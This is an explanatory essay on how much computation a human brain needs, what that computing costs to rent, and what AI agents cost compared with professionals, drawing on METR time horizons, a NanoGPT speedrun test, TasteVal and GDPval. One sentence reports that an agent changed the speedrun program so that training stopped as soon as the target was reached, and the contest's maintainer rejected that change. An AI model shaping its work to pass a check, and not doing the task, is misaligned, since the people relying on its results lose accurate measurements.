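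The simplest way to model an arriving spike is to add the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Sarpeshkar, the engineer who also estimated the retina's computation, allowed 40 FLOP because the effect of a real spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers that estimate and leaves some room for complications he may have missed.

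10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

A computer also has to work out when each of the 10^11 neurons fires. The computation this takes depends on how closely the program models each neuron's electrical behaviour and how often it updates the model.

| Model of a neuron | Time between updates | FLOP/s per neuron | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
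|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold | 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 1 millisecond | 10^4 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 0.1 milliseconds | 10^6 | 10^17 |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model tracks the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think it is more detailed than necessary.

Learning changes the strength of synapses, which some brain models simulate with rules that take only 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The brain also has slower and less precise signals, such as chemicals that spread through the space between cells. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons and may process some information. But Carlsmith cites one study's estimate that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. He assumes that none of this adds much to the total.

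The separate calculations agree partly by design. Carlsmith began with one FLOP per spike and asked what an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover. He calls his high and low choices "neither principled nor fully independent".

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed with one another, and he suspects that those willing to talk to him leaned towards lower figures.

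A physical argument also makes the highest figures unlikely. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and Sandberg calculates that the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 2 × 10^22 erasures per second. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but he doubts that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than this kind of limit allows.

If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, R is 1, and a 1 PFLOP/s machine would only just match it. Carlsmith's range gives an R of 0.01 to 100, which overlaps with Drexler's range of 10 to 1,000 only between 10 and 100. The mechanistic method therefore gives less support to the claim that such a machine greatly exceeds the brain. It also avoids one bias in Drexler's evidence, because counting spikes does not favour tasks that are easy for computers.

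AI Impacts instead compared how much information moves between the parts of a brain and between the parts of a supercomputer. Its estimate, 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, would put R between 0.003 and 0.1. Carlsmith did not check this estimate in detail.

### How a count could be too low

Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, are the largest uncertainty. If they only pass signals on to the cell body, one addition per spike may be enough. But they can also produce spikes of their own, and signals arriving on the same branch can interact.

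Carlsmith discusses a 2020 study in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 10 million multiply-adds per simulated millisecond, which is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. When they removed the effect of a single type of receptor from the detailed model, a network with one small hidden layer was enough.

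The researchers themselves thought a smaller network might do the same job. A system can also be hard to predict without doing much useful computation. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which could not replace a supercomputer even though forecasting it may require one.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to expect dendrites to add little to the computation needed to model a neuron. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without branches needs 1,000 additions and perhaps 10 FLOP to compute the output, or 1,010 FLOP in all. If ten branches each process 100 of the inputs before passing on a result, the total is 1,120 FLOP, about 11% more. Because dendrites divide like a tree, the number of branches cannot exceed the number of inputs.

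However, this calculation assumes that the program handles every input at every step, whereas Carlsmith's range counts only the spikes that arrive. With 1,000 synapses each receiving one spike per second, about one spike arrives per millisecond. If the program had to recompute 100 branches every millisecond, the total could rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

Fine timing has a similar effect. A program that updated every synapse once per millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Updating every synapse in the brain every ten microseconds would take 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s, although such precision may be confined to a few specialised circuits.

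### How a count could be too high

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his findings, Carlsmith (2020) warns that similar methods overestimate the capacity of computers. For example, NVIDIA's V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors (tiny switches) and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how chips work might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is about 200,000 times the chip's real peak of about 10^14. The count is too high because most transistors do only a small part of one operation, or store and move data.

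The brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is probably not too high by as much. If it were 200,000 times too high, the whole brain would need only 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s, half of what an efficient image network uses to label ten pictures per second. But the estimate could plausibly be too high by a smaller factor for the same reason. In locusts, one neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions seems to use its complicated electrical behaviour to do a few steps of arithmetic, including a multiplication. A program could do that arithmetic directly, without modelling the neuron.

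Such shortcuts are hard to find because neuroscientists rarely know what task a circuit performs. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor from an old computer. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods still failed to explain how the chip processed information. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

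### Emulating a brain is a different goal

Much larger numbers appear in work on whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a system that reproduces a brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to produce the same outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, while an emulation would find the memory or find that there was none.

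The required computation depends on how much detail the brain model includes. The estimates that Carlsmith collected run from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of populations of neurons, to about 4 × 10^29, for a molecular simulation of the kind the neuroscientist Henry Markram described. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimate for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules was 10^43. Most participants at a workshop on the subject seemed to expect that the necessary level would be between 10^18 FLOP/s, for a network of spiking neurons, and 10^25, for a model that includes the cells' metabolism.

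An AI developer needs this detail only if it improves the results. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without reproducing any part of his brain. The figures for emulation matter to people who want to study a particular brain or preserve a particular person, but they are weak evidence of what an equally capable AI would cost to run.

A lack of data is a more basic obstacle to brain emulation than hardware. No method can yet record individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics chip can now simulate a whole insect nervous system, and that large clusters have run simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain. For mammals, the main hardware limits are memory and the speed of the links between chips, rather than arithmetic.

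### Buying and renting a PFLOP/s

The hardware needed to match Carlsmith's central estimate has become much cheaper since Drexler made his comparison. The table gives peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, in which the computer stores each number as 16 binary digits.

| Hardware | Price | Peak speed | Price per PFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA machine, 2017 | $150,000 | 0.96 PFLOP/s | $156,000 |
| V100 chip, 2020 | about $10,000 | 0.1 PFLOP/s | $100,000 |
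| H100 chip, 2023 | $30,000 | 1 PFLOP/s | $30,000 |
| H100 chip, 2025 | $26,000 | 1 PFLOP/s | $26,000 |
| Average AI chip sold in late 2025 | varies | varies | $11,000 |

The H100 prices come from the research group Epoch AI, and the last row converts its estimate for all the AI chips sold in the fourth quarter of 2025. Prices have fallen a little less since 2017 than the table suggests, because Drexler's price was for a complete machine and the later ones are for chips alone.

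Epoch AI found that computing performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Given the scatter in the data, the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. New chips cost more than old ones, but their performance has risen more than their price. The GB300, a recent Blackwell model, costs about 5.5 times as much as NVIDIA's P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance.

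Median rental prices, however, have risen. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post for graphics chips. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For chips dating from 2020 to 2023, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60 over the same period. The mix of chips and providers changes each month, so the medians do not track the price of any one product.

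EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October prices for renting an H100. An index of actual transactions with specialised cloud companies was $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower rate, renting the chip continuously for 13 months costs as much as buying it.

Newer chips rent for much more than an H100, even per PFLOP/s. In *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), EconoTimes put the Blackwell models B200 and B300 at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour in late November. Each performs a little over 2 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so renters pay more than $4 an hour per PFLOP/s. The newer chips also have more memory and faster low-precision arithmetic.

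Computing capacity has no single correct price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a market with quotes scattered across large clouds, smaller providers, marketplaces and private contracts. According to a September 2026 price comparison by the software company IntuitionLabs, Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged customers without a long-term contract between $6.88 and $14.24 per chip-hour.

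### The hourly cost of a brain's worth of computing

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak, so its hourly rent is the price of an hour of that capacity. The table uses the transaction price of $2.74 an hour. The third column assumes real programs reach only a third of the peak speed. The wage for comparison is $40 an hour, roughly the US private-sector average.

| Estimate of the brain, FLOP/s | Cost per hour at peak speed | Cost per hour at a third of peak speed | Human wage per hour |
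|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $0.03 | $0.08 | $40 |
| 10^14 | $0.27 | $0.82 | $40 |
| 10^15 | $2.74 | $8.22 | $40 |
| 10^17 | $274 | $822 | $40 |
| 10^21 | $2.7 million | $8.2 million | $40 |

At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15, the machine costs between a fifteenth and a fifth of the wage. At the top of his range, 10^17, it costs 7 to 20 times the wage. The point at which the two are equal is:

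**Break-even capacity = 10^15 × share of peak speed × hourly wage / hourly rent of an H100**

At a wage of $40 an hour, the break-even point is 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for hardware running at full speed and 5 × 10^15 at a third of full speed. If the brain's work takes more computation than that, the person is cheaper. The break-even point rises in proportion to the wage. For a professional who earns $100 an hour, it is between 1.2 × 10^16 and 3.6 × 10^16. At the American federal minimum wage of $7.25, it is between 9 × 10^14 and 2.6 × 10^15, so even the central estimate of the brain's computation would leave little or no saving.

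Carlsmith's range spans four powers of ten, with the break-even point for most wages in the upper half. The machine is therefore probably cheap compared with a person, but if the central estimate is ten times too low, most of that advantage could disappear. Emulating a brain would be far too expensive unless a simple model were enough. At peak speed, 10^18 FLOP/s costs $2,740 an hour, and 10^25 FLOP/s would cost $27 billion an hour.

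The cost of matching the higher estimates could fall to $40 an hour over time. If the performance that renters get for a dollar grew by 49% a year, 10^17 FLOP/s would reach that price in about five years if the hardware ran at peak speed, or about eight years if it ran at a third of peak. 10^21 FLOP/s would take around 30 years. These timelines assume that rents start to follow purchase prices, which they have not done since 2024.

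Better software could shorten the wait by reducing the computation a task takes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on AI tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, much faster than the price of hardware. But the total cost of running the tests has stayed flat or risen, because developers have used larger models and longer reasoning to get better scores.

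### What a price per FLOP/s leaves out

The costs in the table for 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s assume that several programs share a chip. Someone who wants to run just one program has to rent a whole H100 for $2.74 an hour, even if the program needs only a hundredth of the chip's speed.

Serving many users in one batch saves rent as well as energy, because fetching a model's parameters from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 can fetch about 3,350 gigabytes per second. If a model has 40 billion parameters, all active and stored in one byte each, the chip can read all 40 gigabytes about 84 times per second. At 2 FLOP per parameter, writing 84 tokens per second for one user takes 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than 1% of the chip's peak.

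If 50 people use the model at once, the chip does 50 times as much arithmetic in about the same time. It then runs at roughly a third of its peak rate, and the rent per person drops to about 5 cents an hour. In practice, the chip also has to store and fetch each person's earlier text, which limits how many people can share it. A fast assistant that works for one person all day cannot get the full benefit of sharing the chip.

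The hardware must also have enough memory to hold the program. Muse Spark Open takes up just over 400 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80, so it needs at least six H100s, which together rent for about $16 an hour. Keeping pace with one speaker uses only 0.03% of one chip's arithmetic capacity, so a single user pays almost entirely for memory rather than FLOP/s.

A program that stored as much as the brain's synapses would be far more expensive to run. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, which rent for about $3,400 an hour. For 10^15 synapses, the rent would be about $34,000 an hour. Cheaper, slower memory might be enough, since each synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds. Large language models can also do many tasks with less than a hundredth of the storage. But if human abilities required as much memory as the brain seems to have,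 the $2.74 in the table would be much too low even if the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s were exactly right.

The H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for China to comply with American export rules, shows that arithmetic speed alone can be misleading. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar buys about a third as much arithmetic on an H20 as on an H100. But the H20 has slightly more memory and fetches data faster, so it is much better at generating text than its price per FLOP/s suggests.

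Running one job on many chips can make it more expensive, because each chip may sit idle while it waits for results from the others. A job that needs 10^17 FLOP/s, for example, would require a hundred H100s to exchange results continually. A hundred separate programs that need one chip each do not have this problem.

The cost also depends on the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits are enough to model a synapse. If so, the costs in the table fall by about half. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts 32-bit performance instead, which makes the same chips look many times more expensive per FLOP/s. To account for these differences, Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits, so that two 8-bit operations count the same as one 16-bit operation.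 Part of the progress in AI hardware has come from using fewer bits. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found that 16-bit performance grew by 36% a year and that new number formats brought further gains.

Electricity is a small part of the rental price. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which costs about 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. Power becomes a serious constraint at the highest estimate of the brain's computing capacity, 10^21 FLOP/s. Reaching that would take a million H100s, which would draw 700 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station, compared with 20 watts for the brain.

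A much larger part of the rent is profit for the companies involved. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar Google spends on its own TPU v6e chip buys almost six times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. The TPU is a newer design, but Google also pays only its manufacturing partners and not NVIDIA's margin. IntuitionLabs cites estimates that a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB300s costs its owner about $5.7 million to install and $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run. That comes to $2.60 to $2.90 per chip for each hour of use, while the closely related B300 rents for $10.85 an hour.

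If those estimates are right, a company with its own GB300s pays about $1.10 an hour per PFLOP/s, since each chip performs about 2.5 PFLOP/s. Its machines would cost less than a worker paid $40 an hour if the work took less than 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s with the chips running at full speed, or 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s with them running at a third of full speed. But by using the chips itself, the company would give up the rent it could have charged someone else, and while chips are this scarce, that rent is the better measure of the cost of using them.

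## The dollar cost of professional work done by AI agents and by people

Estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by a factor of ten thousand or more, and so do estimates of what it costs to match it. An employer who is choosing between a machine and a person doesn't need any of them. If an AI agent and a professional do the same piece of work, the agent runs up a bill and the professional earns a wage, and dividing one by the other gives the cost ratio:

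**Cost ratio = cost of running the AI on a task / cost of paying a person to do it**

At a cost ratio of 3%, the agent does for $3 what a person does for $100. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of how much of the brain the work occupied, because the wage pays for the whole person.

The drawback is that prices depend on much besides computation. Suppose an agent finishes a two-hour programming job for $6. The cost ratio is 3% if the programmer it replaces earns $100 an hour, but 30% if the programmer earns $10. The $6 also includes profits for the model's seller and for the companies that make and rent out the chips. The ratio also means little without a standard for the quality of the result, since a draft that needs an hour of repairs is worth less than a finished report.

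### Time horizons and the cost of reaching them

Most of the evidence on cost comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI agents. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group times skilled professionals on self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed:

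**Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)**

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. If *k* is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since the agent usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

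METR also publishes token counts for most runs. Multiplying a run's token count by the model's price per token, then dividing by the cost of the human work, gives the run's cost ratio. The most informative runs are successes on tasks about as long as the model's horizon, because they show what the model costs near the limit of its ability. In 2026, the median cost ratio of leading models on these tasks was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Bills had gone up because agents were completing longer tasks, which people would also have charged more to do.

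Suppose a company stops paying for a run once it costs more than a set share of the human cost. The affordable horizon is then the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing within the limit. Since 2024, this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was a quarter of the human cost, 1/32 of it, or absent. High spending therefore cannot explain much of the growth in horizons over that period.

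The figure of 3% is less certain than the trend. It counts only successful runs, and agents may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failures noticeably raises the median for some older reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, whose failed runs cost a lot. The calculation also assumes an even split between text the model read and text it wrote, because the token counts don't separate them, and written text usually costs several times more. However, nobody had asked these agents to save money, so their costs might have been lower if someone had.

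The ratio can also be converted into computing capacity. If a person costs $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 for each hour of human work. That would rent an H100 for 1.3 hours at the October 2026 rate of $2.74 an hour. Unless developers sell access below the cost of their chips, a typical successful run therefore used at most about 10^15 FLOP/s for as long as a person would have taken. This limit matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain, although the calculation doesn't depend on synapse counts. But the agent may have used less, and the tasks are ones that agents can already do.

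### Why Ord found that costs were rising

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He started from a METR chart of how each agent's horizon grows with the budget per task. Human cost is a straight line on this chart, since eight hours of work cost about eight times as much as one. The agents' horizons grow quickly at first and then level off.

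Ord divided the budget by the horizon to get an hourly cost. For each model he looked for the "sweet spot", where this cost is lowest, and a saturation point, where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The sweet spots ranged from 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 for o3. Agents cost far more near the end of their range, where Grok 4 reached $13 an hour and o3 reached $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 at two hours, the same as a human engineer. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that part of the growth in horizons came from spending that could not continue, and that practical use would fall increasingly behind the headline trend.

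The two methods give very different figures for GPT-5. An hourly cost of $120 at a two-hour horizon implies a budget of $240 per task, but when GPT-5 succeeded on tasks that take people one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29.

Part of the gap arises because the chart used o1's prices, which were unusually high, for o3 and GPT-5. Ord suspected this and warned against relying on the finding that these models cost as much as people. But correcting the prices leaves most of the gap, because a horizon depends on the results for tasks of every length.

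Suppose, for example, that an agent completes 90-minute tasks for $1.50 each and some eight-hour tasks for $40 each. If its operator caps spending at $1.50 per task, the agent still completes the 90-minute tasks but fails all the eight-hour ones. Those failures lower the fitted curve and shorten the horizon. To restore a 90-minute horizon, the operator has to raise the cap to $40. Dividing $40 by 1.5 hours gives almost $27 an hour, although the 90-minute tasks cost only $1 an hour.

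Similarly, above a budget of about $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from tasks that take people between 4 and 16 hours. With updated prices, dividing budgets by horizons gives $5 to $59 an hour, depending on the model. That is 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful tasks near the horizon.

Ord's figure is therefore best read as the spending limit an operator must accept to get a model's full measured ability, divided by the hours in its horizon. The cost ratio measures what a typical success costs, which is what a company needs to know if it can choose its tasks and stop expensive runs. Someone who wants the hardest work a model can do will run into the diminishing returns that Ord describes. The results with spending limits are better evidence on whether the trend depends on unaffordable spending, because they come from direct tests and cover more models.

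They do not show what will happen with newer, more expensive models, whose financial case depends heavily on the job. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, is already too expensive to justify for many tasks.

### Whose hour the agent replaces

The human cost in the ratio also depends on who does the task. METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might need much less time. If that person would take a third as long at the same wage, a cost ratio of 3% becomes 9%. METR gives this difference in familiarity as one reason why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a professional's eight-hour working day. The tasks are also cleaner than most work, because a program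 can score the result and nobody has to consult a colleague or a client. Agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

Horizons also vary between fields by several orders of magnitude. They were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen. The low cost of an hour of programming is therefore little evidence about the cost of an hour of work in another occupation.

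Even within software, equal proportional increases in the horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons may reflect models passing through this range of 2 to 30 minutes.

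METR also considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) wrote that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

A time horizon is measured on tasks that an agent either passes or fails. Much professional work has no point at which it is finished, because a program can always be made a little faster or a design a little better. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for such work called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

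METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Although the model is tiny by current standards, the work resembles some of what AI companies do. Muon, a training method invented for the contest, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

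To estimate what people's work costs, the researchers interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. These records took 142 hours of work and made training 9.8% faster, which is about 14 hours per 1%. The researchers also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code. This gave a lower figure, which they corrected upwards using the interviews. They settled on 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

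The estimate probably leaves out a good deal of thinking. One contestant, who set 18 records over the year, also reported about 500 hours of background work and discussion in that time. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours for the six records. If other contestants do as much unrecorded thinking, a 1% improvement costs closer to $5,000.

The agents started from the program that set a record of 85.56 seconds in March 2026. METR ran six models once each, spending up to about $10,000 per run over five days, and then retested the results to remove gains that were only noise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a program about 1.5% faster than the starting one.

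The agents had 32 H100s available throughout and used them freely. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, which leaves only $330 to $990 of a $3,300 budget for running the model. The two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records combined, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas. METR thinks a better setup would make the agents cheaper without making their best result much better.

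Because of that limit on the best result, agents do better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. METR compares the work to picking apples, with agents quickly taking the low ones and people working more slowly but reaching higher branches. An agent soon finds the easy improvements, such as settings that need adjusting, and then finds little more. Running it again doesn't double the gain, because the second run mostly finds the same improvements. People keep making progress for longer. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, most of them combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One of the changes he rejected stopped training as soon as the model reached the target.

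He also thought some of the changes were good. GPT-5.5 identified slow data loading from its own logs and rewrote that part of the program, much as a human contestant might have.

Expenditure horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. The table gives METR's results for three prices. Dividing each horizon by the price of 1% gives the speedup at that horizon.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speedup at that point | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speedup at that point |
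|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.1% | $160 | 0.2% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

When the price of human work rises from $2,500 to $10,000, the horizons grow more than fourfold but the speedups hardly change, because the agents have stopped finding improvements. A long expenditure horizon can therefore reflect expensive human work as well as a good agent. Even the longest horizon in this contest was small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that had gone into the records.

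Starting from such a well-developed program made the test hard. In an earlier analysis of the contest, METR classified each idea by how obvious it was. Shallow and moderate ideas had produced a speedup of about 21 times, out of 31 times in all. Many of these ideas were existing techniques that somebody had to notice and apply. An agent that is good only at this kind of work could be very useful on a program that few people have tried to improve, but much less useful on one that dozens of people have worked on for two years.

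The models have also improved since. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a related version of the contest and measures how much of the gap to the human record each model closed. GPT-5.5 closed 8% and Opus 4.8 closed 39%, while the newer Claude Fable 5 closed 82% over almost nine days. These scores can't be converted into expenditure horizons because there is no human cost to compare them with, but repeating METR's test with Fable 5 would probably give a longer horizon. If agents' returns stopped falling off faster than people's, there would be no budget at which people became the better buy. In another note, METR (2026) judges that agents' returns still fall off sooner on most tasks, but that this could change.

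### Designing experiments for a thirtieth of the price

Since experiments made up most of the cost in the speedrun, an agent that needed fewer of them would be much cheaper. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the skill of getting by with fewer experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the best training text from a large, messy collection. The model or person being tested only designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the programs. Each attempt could use one H100 for 40 hours.

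The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for every problem, and kept the best human attempt on each. They compared how much computation the best expert and the model used to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours on the chip to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differed greatly between problems.

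An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip and the coding agent. An average expert attempt cost $9,123 on the same basis, nearly all of it salary at $119 an hour. The AI run therefore cost 3.1% as much as the expert attempt, almost the same ratio as in METR's data, although the tasks and method were different. The ratio for matching the human result may be lower still, because each problem had three experts on average, so finding the best attempt took about $27,000 of work.

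The agent's cost was also easy to change. In early trials, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the fees for the model that designed the experiments about fivefold by making better use of saved earlier work, without changing performance. When they made the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its total cost rose by 53% and its efficiency by an estimated 38%, although the sample was too small to rule out no gain in efficiency.

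Leading models' efficiency in using computation has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' solutions for ideas with no precedent in the literature and found none. The human experts had none either, so combining known methods was evidently the way to do well within 40 hours on one chip. The result fits the pattern from the speedrun, since these were new problems with small budgets, where easy improvements were still available.

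The problems were also unusually easy to score. When the researchers hid the scoring method for four of them, so that the model had to judge its own progress, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems the drop could be chance. The models were worse than the best people at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing had changed and later ignored any gain smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

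### Other occupations

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals averaging 14 years of experience supplied tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4.

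OpenAI estimated that models did these tasks for about 1% of what the experts cost. The estimate covers only the fee for running the model, not the time people spend writing instructions, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of their work. Every task also came with its instructions and files, whereas in practice finding out what a client wants can be a large part of a job.

Kan and colleagues object that GDPval selects occupations by their share of the economy, when AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their own test, GDPx, covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, where they expect the strongest models to matter most. GDPx is a sensible way to follow the most capable models, but GDPval's broad selection is more useful for estimating how much ordinary work AI could do at a profit. A sample of the most promising fields would make AI look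 more widely profitable than it is.

Epoch AI set a harder standard by testing models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and the graders judge the results as they would a colleague's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average.

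A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

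The value of work that scores 82% depends on what is missing, and isn't necessarily 82% of the value of an employee's work. If the draft lacks a section that a colleague can add in an hour, it may still save most of a week, but if the model has missed the main finding, the colleague may have to redo the analysis. Hong's result and OpenAI's can both be right, because a client may prefer the model's version of a well-defined document while an employer still can't give the model the whole job.

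### Counting failures and checking

At its 50% horizon an agent fails half the time, and somebody usually has to find out which half. Suppose a task takes a professional two hours at $120 an hour, or $240. An agent's attempt costs 3% of that, about $7. A professional on the same wage then spends 12 minutes checking the result, which costs $24, or 10% of the price of the task. If the agent has failed, the professional does the whole job by hand. As a share of the human price, the average cost is:

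**Full cost ratio = *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)**

where *a* is the cost of the attempt, *c* the cost of checking and *p* the chance of success. Here the total is 3% + 10% + 50% = 63%, or about $151. The agent saves 37%, far less than the 97% that its own bill suggests.

The saving disappears when *a* + *c* equals *p*. If an attempt costs 3% as much as a person's work and has a 50% chance of success, this happens when checking takes 47% as long as the work, or about 56 minutes. The table gives the full cost ratio for other cases with the same attempt cost.

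| Chance of success | Checking takes 5% of the human time | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 108% | 133% |
| 50% | 58% | 78% | 103% |
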